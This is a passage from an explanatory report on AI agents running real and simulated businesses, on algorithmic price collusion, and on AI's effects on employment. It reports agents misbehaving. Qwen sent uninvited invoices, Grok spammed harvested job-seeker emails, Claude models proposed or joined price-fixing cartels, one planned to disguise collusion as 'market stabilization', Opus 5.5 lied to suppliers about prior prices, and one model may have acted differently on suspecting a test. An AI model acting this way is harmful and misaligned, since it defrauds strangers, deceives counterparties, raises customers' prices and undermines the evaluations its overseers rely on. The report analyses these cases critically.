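Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 opened a service that audits computer code and emailed free reports to people whose code was public. When email providers began to block its messages, it switched to invoices, because the payment company Stripe emails those to customers directly. It sent 50 invoices, for $49 to $599 each, to people who had ordered nothing. At one point in its written reasoning, it considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and concluded that it was a legitimate way to sell. These invoices and a few more from xAI's Grok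 4.5 totaled $12,431.

Grok also collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from the technology forum Hacker News and offered to rewrite the job seekers' résumés for a fee. One recipient complained on the forum of getting about three emails a day. Other agents did very little. Meta's Muse, for example, paused itself for more than 40 hours in a row.

The seven businesses had no revenue, apart from $5 that Grok paid itself. They spent about $360 on real-world purchases and about $2,800 on the models, which suggests how much the MMM-Bench losses may leave out. The models cost roughly $5.50 an hour for each agent over the 72-hour run. This is far below a manager's wage, but the agents produced nothing of value, and most were inactive for most of the run.

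The people who received the spam and invoices bore much of the harm. Bottleneck Labs stopped the agents and cancelled every invoice after some recipients complained. The staff had access to a record of every message and tool call, but the recipients noticed the problem first. An owner on the loop may likewise have all the records she needs and not look at them in time.

MMM-Bench bans cold outreach, although many human salespeople email strangers. The ban probably prevented few sales, since the seven unrestricted agents sent 2,797 emails and sold nothing.

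### The office shop that learned to make money

The longest-running physical trial began as a small shop in the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic, with a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in spring 2025, when Andon Labs had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the shop for about a month. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on the messaging service Slack. People from Andon Labs filled the shelves and, without telling the agent, also played the wholesaler.

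Claudius was good at finding suppliers, including two that sold a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. It was much worse at making a profit. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. After someone jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a dense metal, it bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it paid. Customers persuaded it to give them discount codes and free goods. For a while, it told them to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

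Claudius also failed to learn from advice. A member of staff pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when almost all its customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. On the night of 31 March it began to describe itself as a person, and on the morning of 1 April it promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic could not fully explain this episode.

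For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claudius a newer model, software to track customers and stock, and a tool to collect payment before ordering anything. They also added a second agent as chief executive to set targets and pressure Claudius, according to Anthropic. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. The business expanded to New York and London, and most of its loss-making weeks disappeared. Anthropic still found the agents naive about contracts, security threats and impostors.

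In June 2026, Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune that the vending business had become almost boring and that he doubted people could do much better. He gave no financial accounts to support this, and his company built the system. His judgement fits the second-phase results, but a small shop with regular customers is an easier test than most. Anthropic's employees walked past the machine every day, told the agent what they wanted and kept coming back after it made mistakes. The project's staff also had a year to repair the agent's tools.

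### A café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco

In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs put an agent based on Google's Gemini, called Mona, in charge of a new café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, advertised jobs and opened accounts with bakeries. Human baristas made the coffee. By 12 May the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000 of its budget, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), which draws on Associated Press reporting.

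Part of that money covered the one-time cost of setting up the café. The ordering errors look more worrying. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. It ordered too much bread on some days and ordered it too late on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that when the staff objected, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Andon Labs blamed the repeated orders on the limited amount of text the model can consider at once. Once an old order dropped out of that text, Mona no longer had any record of it. One error leads to others in this way, and each new order might look reasonable to somebody who saw only that order.

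The San Francisco shop, Andon Market, had a larger budget. In April, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave Luna, an agent running on a version of Anthropic's Claude, $100,000 and a company card. It told Luna to open a shop and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the books, candles and games to sell, set prices and opening hours, and hired staff after phone calls of five to 15 minutes. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that by August the shop had made sales but no profit.

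Luna's mistakes resemble Mona's. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and had to email every employee asking if anyone could come in. Two psychiatrists who visited when Luna was offline couldn't buy anything because nobody had authorised the employee in the shop to take their money. After about two weeks of emails and failed payment links, they received their two mugs, which were broken.

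In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed a worker, which the company believed was the first dismissal by an AI manager. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's own handbook required a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, but Luna had lost track of the handbook and repeatedly excused the lateness, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). A person at Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna then recommended only a formal warning, and chose dismissal after further prompting, as Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out.

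The worker lost the job largely because people intervened, so the case is weak evidence that an agent can manage staff alone. Petersson said that a human manager would have dismissed the worker much sooner. Luna took longer because it forgot the rules, and it could as easily have forgotten a reason to keep somebody. Andon Labs formally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay, a protection that workers at an ordinary company managed by an agent might not have.

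Luna seems to handle smaller matters with little supervision. A post by Luna in *On Running a Real Business* lists orders of tinned seafood and greeting cards, art consignments and work schedule changes, none of which a person approved first. When a checkout tool broke, Luna asked its human "Board" for help. This is the agent's own account, but it matches the pattern in the dismissal that people step in when something breaks or the stakes are high. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows the shop still open in December, with Luna now running on Claude Fable 5.2.

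### Why agents do better in simulation and in old businesses

Scores in simulations have risen steadily, and an established vending business ran well. But the new online businesses lost money, and neither the café nor the shop had shown a profit when last reported. Part of the difference is how the businesses got customers. In Vending-Bench 2 the simulation supplies them, and in Anthropic's office they were already in the building. The agents in MMM-Bench and the Bottleneck Labs trial had to find strangers who wanted something and persuade them to pay for it. The trials suggest that agents are better at buying stock and negotiating than at choosing a product and advertising it.

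The range of tasks also matters. A vending machine sells a few dozen things and needs little besides restocking, while a café has to manage fresh food, staff, permits and the limits of its kitchen. Petersson told Fortune that the simpler the operation, the better the AI does. He expects agents to be able to run a company like Walmart in perhaps two years and health care in five. Those are guesses by a founder whose business depends on the idea, and neither the café nor the shop has tested an agent at close to that scale.

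Several features of the trials make agents look worse than they are. A person's new online shop would probably also be losing money after three days, and the café's first month included its opening costs. Many websites try to block software that acts like a person, so an agent can fail to place an advert for reasons unrelated to its business judgment. Five businesses per model are also too few to rank the models. One funeral business accounts for half of Fable's total loss, and without it Fable's average loss would have been $128 instead of $203.

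Human help has the opposite effect. People at Andon Labs signed the lease, employed the staff, stocked the machines, repaired the tools and reminded Luna of its rules, and the baristas kept Mona's eggs out of the oven. The published results include no cost for this work. A firm that copied the Stockholm café would have to pay someone to catch mistakes like the one with the eggs, which is part of a manager's job.

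The results therefore give little support to the idea that a company without people could take customers from well-run competitors today. They are less informative about a firm that already has customers and staff and hands over one part of the loop at a time. Such a firm avoids the task at which the agents did worst, and its employees can catch many of the errors. After the first, unprofitable phase of Project Vend, Anthropic observed that an AI manager could be adopted without being perfect if it matched human performance at a lower cost in some cases. It may already do so for a vending machine in an office.

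## Price-fixing and shared errors when agents trade with each other

A firm that lets an agent set its prices mainly risks its own money. If its competitors do the same, all of the firms' customers can lose too, even when every agent does its job well. Pricing agents may learn to keep prices high, and shopping agents that share a flaw may make prices reflect what people want less accurately.

### How two sellers can keep prices high without agreeing

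Economists call it algorithmic collusion when learning software keeps prices above the competitive level although nobody designed it to. Suppose two vending machines stand side by side, each run by an agent that pays $1.50 for a bottle of soda. Customers always buy a total of 100 bottles a day. They buy from the cheaper machine, or split evenly if the prices are equal.

| Prices | Seller A's daily profit | Seller B's daily profit |
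|---|---|---|
| Both charge $2.15 | $32.50 | $32.50 |
| A charges $2.14, B charges $2.15 | $64 | $0 |
| Both charge $1.60 | $5 | $5 |

A nearly doubles its profit for a day by cutting its price one cent. But if B retaliates the next morning and both end up charging $1.60, A earns $109 over ten days instead of the $325 it would have earned without the cut. The cut pays only if A looks no further than two days ahead. The agents can keep the higher price without exchanging messages or promises if each learns, by trial or by reasoning, that cutting its price leads to further cuts.

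Fast software strengthens this effect. If B responds within an hour instead of a day, A's gain from undercutting falls from $31.50 to about $1.30. Customers pay $55 a day more than they would at $1.60.

### Evidence from simulations and petrol stations

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed that software can reach such prices by itself. They used Q-learning, in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of each action's long-run payoff. In their simulated market, where a product costs $1 to supply, two competing sellers would charge about $1.47 each, and a monopolist who owned both would charge about $1.92. Full collusion would therefore raise prices by 31% and profits by about half.

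The programs settled on prices above the competitive level. They responded to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices, then gradually raised them again over several rounds. Retaliation may not fully explain the high prices. Hadfield and Koh point to research suggesting that learning programs sometimes stop trying low prices too early and never learn that those prices would be more profitable. In such cases, an authority would find no threats between the sellers.

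Q-learning programs also need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether real firms would use them. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied actual prices at German petrol stations. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that pricing software raised margins there only when all local competitors had adopted it. This looks more like weaker competition than better judgement of demand, which should have helped a station even when its rival had no such software. Competition can weaken easily in petrol because the product is nearly identical everywhere and stations post their prices on large signs.

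### Language models as pricing agents

Language models can set prices without special training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents based on GPT-4 into Calvano's market for 300 rounds. In each round, each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, then wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention collusion or say that its competitor was software. The agents could not exchange messages.

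The researchers tested two sets of instructions in 21 runs each, and prices ended above the competitive level with both. One set repeated the importance of profit and led to profits close to a monopolist's. The other mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales volume, and prices rose less. Agents given the first set could also state this fact when asked, so the wording seems to have changed what they focused on. An owner could therefore raise her customers' prices unintentionally through how she phrases her instructions.

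Fish and colleagues then looked for the cause of the high prices in the agents' notes. Of 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers reset the simulations to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war and let it continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Expected retaliation against price cuts therefore seems to partly explain the high prices, which also appeared with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

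Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested a market where collusion should be harder, because the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. They first paired seven older learning programs in all 28 possible ways. After ten million rounds, prices were close to cost in 25 of the pairings. Language-model agents that set a price every round and saw a full record of recent prices kept prices high. But agents that saw only a summary of past results, and chose a mix of prices every 25 rounds, moved their prices towards cost when they faced each other. In some mixed markets, one agent held a high price while the other repeatedly sold just below it, and both prices stayed above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that authorities need to examine how a firm has set up its agent, as well as the model and its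 instructions.

### Whether high prices would survive in real markets

These simple laboratory markets usually contain two similar sellers, while real firms use different software, have different data and plan over different periods. Keppo and colleagues tested how much such differences matter with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. They made agents patient or short-sighted by telling the agents to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

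| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more data on rival prices than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
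| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The objection is strong for markets with many sellers. If five vending machines shared the 100 customers at $2.15, each would earn $13 a day, and one that undercut the others would earn $64, so each has much more to gain from undercutting than it would with only one rival. A lamp shop with hundreds of online rivals would probably benefit little from this kind of pricing agent.

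The objection is weaker for a small town with two petrol stations or a route with two airlines. Differences in patience and data reduced the price rise in the experiment but did not eliminate it. Differences in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Real competitors may also be more alike than the objection implies, since few companies supply the models. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of a supplier selling agents that are good at keeping prices high when they meet each other, which would give competing firms a reason to buy the same one.

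There is still little field evidence on language models. Fish and colleagues report that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. They also cite Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), who found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Collusion could explain this, but so could firms getting better at judging what customers will pay.

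Explicitly instructing agents to avoid collusion may be a simple remedy, since Keppo and colleagues found that agents respond to such an instruction. But the owner would have to give it, and she profits from the high prices.

### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

The laboratory agents could communicate only through their prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of Andon Labs' vending simulation, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other, which lets them form an open cartel.

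Some AI agents have proposed fixing prices with their competitors. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports that in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described five games between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never accepted them. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, though these samples are too small to give precise rates. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later planned a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

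The bottle prices in the example above come from another simulated contest, held in July, which Reece (2026) summarises. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that all the sellers charge at least $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. The models often broke agreements in these contests. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across its runs, GPT broke two and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 also moved towards similar schemes after noting that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law.

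Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of these three newer models colluded in their four games in September. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, but Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games without joining a cartel.

All three still deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 once reduced the prices it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts. In another run, after its supplier refused a discount, it told a new supplier that it was already paying the discounted price, and the new supplier matched it. A supplier that relies on such claims loses money, and its quotes reflect the cost of its goods less accurately.

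Models may also behave differently because they recognise the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered details from the benchmark's paper and suspected that supplier bankruptcies and customer complaints were traps. An agent that recognises a simulation might fix prices because no real customer will pay them, or refuse because it expects somebody to grade its conduct. The cartel counts are therefore weak evidence of how often agents would fix prices in real shops, but they do show that a goal of making money can be enough for some models to propose price-fixing.

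*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* points out that agents may communicate in ways people do not notice, and that it may be impossible to attribute intent to them in the usual sense. Price-fixing between agents may therefore be harder to recognise than when a person proposes a price floor by email.

### How shopping agents could sharpen competition

Only sellers have had agents in these examples, but buyers can use them too. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to greatly reduce transaction costs, meaning the time and money spent finding sellers, comparing offers, negotiating and checking that the other side delivers. An agent can request many quotes at once and keep trying after repeated failures at little extra cost. It could also give someone who buys a house once a decade some of the experience of a professional who trades every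 day.

Agents that search quickly should put pressure on sellers to lower their prices. Suppose one shop charges $29 for a lamp and another charges $26, but finding the second shop takes half an hour. Many people will sensibly pay the extra $3. If an agent can find the cheaper shop in seconds, the first shop loses those customers unless it lowers its price. Wider searches can also bring more sellers into the same market. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, going from three sellers to five cut the price rise from 36% to 3%.

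Shopping agents could also make it harder to keep a tacit agreement. In the vending example, every customer notices a one-cent difference, which real people often would not. If only half of B's customers switched, A would earn $48 on the day it undercut B, instead of $64. Agents that notice every cent therefore increase the reward for undercutting. But sellers can use the same tools to detect each other's cuts and retaliate sooner, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

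Making transactions easier also creates problems. Shahidi and colleagues note that many employers now receive several times more job applications than in earlier years because applying has become so easy. A lamp manufacturer that receives 10,000 automated requests for quotes a day might stop answering most of them, which could make it harder for small buyers to get a price.

### When agents' mistakes do not cancel out

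A shopping agent can also misjudge what its principal wants. Hadfield and Koh distinguish two resulting harms. The principal gets a worse lamp, as if she had chosen badly herself. The second harm affects other people, because producers use prices to judge what customers want. If many agents overvalue a lamp, its price rises and factories make more of it, although nobody wanted more.

In their account, prices remain informative despite agents' mistakes if each buyer is too small to affect the price noticeably, and if the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If either condition fails, prices may mislead.

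The second condition is more fragile. Suppose *n* agents each misjudge the value of a lamp by a typical amount σ, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ. Unrelated errors have a ρ of 0, and identical errors have a ρ of 1. The typical error of the average of their estimates is σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). The table shows this as a share of one agent's typical error.

| Correlation between errors | 100 buyers | 1,000 buyers | 1 million buyers |
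|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 55% | 55% |

If a typical buying agent misjudges the lamp's value by $6, the average estimate of 1,000 independent agents is off by about 19 cents. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average is off by about $3.29, which makes it roughly as accurate as the average of three independent agents. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the shared part of the error never cancels out.

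The 0.3 is only an illustration. People make correlated mistakes too, since they see the same adverts and follow the same fashions, so it matters whether agents are more alike than the people they replace. They could easily be if millions of them run on a few models. A systematic bias is even worse than a correlation. If a seller finds a product description that makes every agent overvalue the lamp by $2, the average will be $2 too high however many buyers there are.

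Some distortions could help consumers. Hadfield and Koh cite models in which biased recommendations or imperfect purchases push prices down, sometimes by enough to outweigh the harm from the agents' mistakes. For example, if agents refused to recommend an overpriced lamp even to people who would have bought it, a monopolist selling the lamp might have to lower its price.

### Shared models in financial markets

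Finance is exposed to both collusion and correlated error. Fish and colleagues cite Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), who show that trading programs based on Q-learning can let speculators sustain profits above the competitive level. Gary Gensler, when he chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, similarly worried that AI programs might cooperate without human involvement, benefiting a few sophisticated speculators at other investors' expense.

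Correlated errors could do more sudden damage. Suppose 1,000 funds hold the same bond, and each fund's agent has a 1% chance each day of wrongly deciding to sell it. If the errors are independent, about ten funds sell by mistake each day, and other traders can easily buy what they sell. If all the agents share a model and always make this mistake together, no fund sells by mistake on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 sell on the other day. The average is still ten a day, but when all the funds sell at once, there may be almost nobody left to buy.

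The first sales can then cause more. Some agents may sell because the price has fallen below a limit, and others because they take the fall as bad news about the borrower. A human trader might stop and call a colleague, but an agent can sell before anyone has looked. Much simpler programs worsened the 2010 flash crash in a similar way.

The Financial Stability Board in 2025 and the Bank of England in April 2026 saw little sign that financial firms relied on AI heavily enough for this to happen, but firms could quickly expand their use of it.

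Supervisors may also find the danger hard to measure by examining one firm at a time. In the bond example, a fund that tested its own agent would find the same 1% error rate whether the agent's errors were independent of those at other funds or identical to them. Only somebody who compared several funds could tell the difference, as the Bank of England's advisory panel warned.

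## Job losses and the fear of falling demand

Looking at one firm at a time can also mislead about jobs. If the lamp shop replaces its assistant with an agent, one person loses a job. But the shop may then cut its prices, sell more lamps and hire a packer, or it may take customers from a rival, which then lays off someone else.

People who worry about AI and work often treat three claims as one: that agents replace tasks, that they reduce employment, and that the lost wages reduce total demand, which is all spending by households, firms and governments. Data on how people use AI can support the claim about tasks. Supporting the claim about employment requires a comparison with similar workers whom AI affects less, and supporting the claim about demand requires evidence from the whole economy.

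AI does some tasks that people used to do, although most US firms that use it still use it only to help with existing work. Automating tasks doesn't always eliminate jobs. In *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025) found that French firms' employment and sales rose after they adopted AI. Employment grew even in occupations that other researchers had classed as replaceable. It rose when firms used AI for some purposes, such as IT security, and fell when they used it for others, such as administrative work. But a firm can grow by taking customers from firms without AI, so total employment could still fall.

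### What the 2026 employment studies found

Three studies published in 2026 look at employment more broadly. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the US payroll company ADP. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026), published with the Banque de France, the country's central bank, reports French results. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), from Statistics Canada, examines national employment data. All three concern generative AI in general, so they can't separate the effect of agents from that of chatbots. Exposure here means how easily AI could do an occupation's tasks or help with them.

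| Study | Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month, up to June 2026 | Workers aged 22 to 25 in more and less exposed occupations | Employment in exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | French hires, departures and headcount since late 2022 | More and less exposed occupations; firms that use AI intensively and other firms | Larger fall in permanent hires of young people, fewer departures, no clear difference in headcount |
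| Mehdi and Frenette | Canadian employment, November 2022 to December 2025 | Jobs that AI is more likely to replace and other jobs | Employment generally grew in both |

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. For every 100 young people working in the exposed occupations at the start, there were about 89 at the end. If those occupations had grown as fast as the others, there would have been about 110.

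The 19% gap is not a count of jobs AI destroyed. Some young people who would have become programmers may have found less exposed work, which would widen the gap by lowering employment in more exposed jobs and raising it in less exposed ones. Employment of the whole age group fell by only 1.9%, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

Two findings suggest that AI explains at least part of the gap. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, though a slump in demand for software, for example, should have hurt them too. The losses for young workers were also largest in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mostly use it as an aid.

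Adjusting for education weakens the result, however. In a sample of firms that goes back to 2018, young workers' employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's share of graduates, the difference fell to 9 points. After they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, the remaining 8-point difference could be due to chance. Employers may have turned away from young graduates for reasons other than AI. But if AI mainly does graduates' work, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

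### Why the findings differ

Much of the difference comes from whether a study counts hires or employees. Suppose a firm with 100 employees used to replace 15 people who left each year, and now only 10 leave and are replaced. It still has 100 employees, but a graduate looking for work finds a third fewer openings. This seems to be roughly what happened in France. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop in hiring at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, but Bergeaud and colleagues found no clear difference in total headcount at firms that use AI intensively.

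In the US, too, the gap comes from reduced hiring. Since 2022, employees in both exposed and less exposed occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs.

Remote work may account for some of the decline. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examines 243 million new hires and 407 million online job adverts in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. According to HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring largely disappears in these data when the analysis separates it from the effect of working from home. The two effects are hard to separate because the tasks people can do remotely, such as drafting and data processing, are also the ones language models do best, as Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) points out.

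When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, the difference shrank only from 18 points to 15. The studies may disagree because one follows hires in four countries up to 2025 and the other follows employees at US firms up to mid-2026. By the simpler measure, the US gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Large firms and exposed occupations also make up a larger share of the ADP sample than of the whole economy, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

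Mehdi and Frenette mention that Canada's economy has also faced the adjustment after the pandemic, rapid population changes and trade tensions with the US, any of which could hide or imitate an effect of AI. Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* reports that employment grew more slowly among young Canadians than among people aged 30 to 49. But Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that Canadian firms have hired less since chatbots became widely available, whether or not the jobs were exposed to AI. Almost 90% of the firms that adopted AI reported no change in employment. A newer Statistics Canada study also found little evidence that AI explains the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

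Some of the worst Canadian unemployment figures are for teenagers, who rarely do office work. CSLS's *Weak Hiring, Not Layoffs, Behind Canada's Youth Unemployment Surge* (2026) found that the rise in youth unemployment was concentrated among teenagers, whose rate had climbed above 20% by mid-2026. The Bank of Canada did find that unemployed people in occupations highly exposed to AI have had more trouble finding work than others. But it measured this change from 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release, so AI may not have started it.

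There is fairly good evidence that young people have a harder time getting jobs exposed to AI, but weaker evidence that AI is the main cause. None of these studies shows that AI has reduced total employment. The French treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that research cannot yet determine the total effect, partly because firms still use AI only modestly.

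### A scenario in which falling demand feeds on itself

A much darker outcome attracted wide attention in February 2026, when the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", by James van Geelen and Alap Shah. Its main text, CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), takes the form of a memo from June 2028 that looks back on an economic collapse. It describes itself as "a scenario, not a prediction". The collapse has five steps:

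1. AI agents improve, and firms lay off office workers. Profits and share prices rise at first.
2. The workers spend less. Many take lower-paid jobs, and the extra competition pushes wages down there too. One fictional product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to driving for Uber for $45,000.
3. Firms that sell to consumers lose sales. Software companies that charge per user also suffer, because a client that dismisses 15% of its staff cancels 15% of its licences.
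4. Thinner profit margins push these firms to replace more of their own staff. One fictional company used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million.
5. The next layoffs reduce spending again. Borrowers begin to default, and the financial system makes the slump worse.

In one hypothetical scenario, unemployment has reached 10.2% by June 2028 and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, is 38% below its peak. Shopping agents add to the damage by finding cheaper alternatives to delivery apps, estate agents and payment cards.

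Millions of people viewed the report online, and the share prices of major technology and financial companies fell, reportedly because of it. Chinese investors largely disregarded it. The sell-off is weak evidence that the scenario is likely, since investors may also sell a share because they expect others to sell it.

### When a spiral would stop

Whether layoffs keep causing more layoffs depends on how large each round is relative to the last. If *L* initial layoffs lead to another round *g* times as large, and each later round grows or shrinks by the same factor, the total is *L*(1 + *g* + *g*² + …). When *g* is below 1, this adds up to *L*/(1 − *g*). When *g* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, so layoffs would continue until no workers were left.

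| *g* | Jobs lost after 10 rounds, if the first round costs 100,000 | Final total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 125,000 | 125,000 |
| 0.5 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.8 | 446,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.9 | 651,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1.0 | 1,000,000 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 1,594,000 | no limit |

The fictional company's budget allows a rough estimate of *g*, measured here in lost wages instead of jobs. The company cuts its wage bill by $30 million, pays AI suppliers $15 million more and keeps the other $15 million. The estimate assumes that the dismissed workers find no other jobs and spend 80 cents less for every dollar of lost pay, and that businesses spend 60% of their revenue on wages. The table adds one offsetting effect at a time.

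| Effect added | Fall in spending | Wages lost in the next round | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $24.0 million | $14.4 million | 0.48 |
| Owners spend 30% of their extra profit | $19.5 million | $11.7 million | 0.39 |
| AI suppliers spend 60% of their extra revenue on data centres, power and staff | $10.5 million | $6.3 million | 0.21 |
| Government benefits replace 30% of lost wages | $3.3 million | $2.0 million | 0.07 |
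| The company uses $5 million of its savings to cut prices | $0.8 million | $0.5 million | 0.02 |

These percentages are illustrative, but *g* stays below 1 even in the first row. The workers save some of their pay in good times, so their spending falls by less than their income, and only part of each dollar of lost sales would have gone to wages. Weak spending alone therefore would not cause an endless spiral, but in the scenario, firms with falling sales also replace people they would otherwise have kept. For *g* to reach 1 in the first row, these firms would have to cut another $15.6 million in wages, which is more than the fall in sales alone removes.

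Some of the offsetting effects may be weaker than in the table. Genre and Parpais describe a survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026. The firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years but did not expect their selling prices to fall significantly. If prices hardly fall, the firms' owners keep more of the savings, and they would probably spend less of that money than their customers would.

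Digital investment has boosted growth more in the US than in France, according to *Avec l'essor de l'intelligence artificielle générative, l'investissement numérique tire davantage la croissance* (2026), from Insee, France's statistics office. A country that loses office jobs but imports its chips and AI services would benefit less from such investment.

A crisis can raise *g* too. In the scenario, professionals who still have jobs save more because they fear losing them, and mortgage lenders begin to doubt borrowers who used to look safe. But the interest rate on ten-year US government debt also falls from 4.3% to 3.2%, an offsetting effect that gets little emphasis in the scenario. If mortgage rates fell as much, a household that refinanced a $400,000 mortgage would save about $4,400 in interest in the first year.

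A *g* below 1 rules out an endless spiral, but not a deep recession. If *g* is 0.8, total job losses are five times those in the first round. Better AI could also cause a new first round of job losses every year, even if demand did not fall.

### The critics and the question of speed

A Financial Times headline called the scenario's economics "extreme and improbable", and The Economist argued that the report got its economics wrong. One weak point is "ghost GDP", the scenario's name for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. All output in those accounts is also somebody's income. If AI produces the output, that income goes to shareholders, AI companies, their suppliers or the government. Demand falls if those recipients save much more than the workers did and nobody borrows the savings to spend or invest. But then firms can't sell everything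 they make, and output should soon fall too.

The scenario also treats some transfers as losses. In it, commissions for home buyers' agents fall from at least 2.5% to under 1%. An agent loses more than $6,000 on a $400,000 home, but the buyer and seller keep that money and can spend it on something else.

Another objection is that automation has sometimes increased employment. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers rose for about twenty years. CitriniResearch anticipates this argument and replies that AI keeps improving at the jobs displaced workers would move to. That reply is serious if AI can soon do most new jobs as well, but it is weaker for care, building and other manual work, because robots would have to take over those jobs too.

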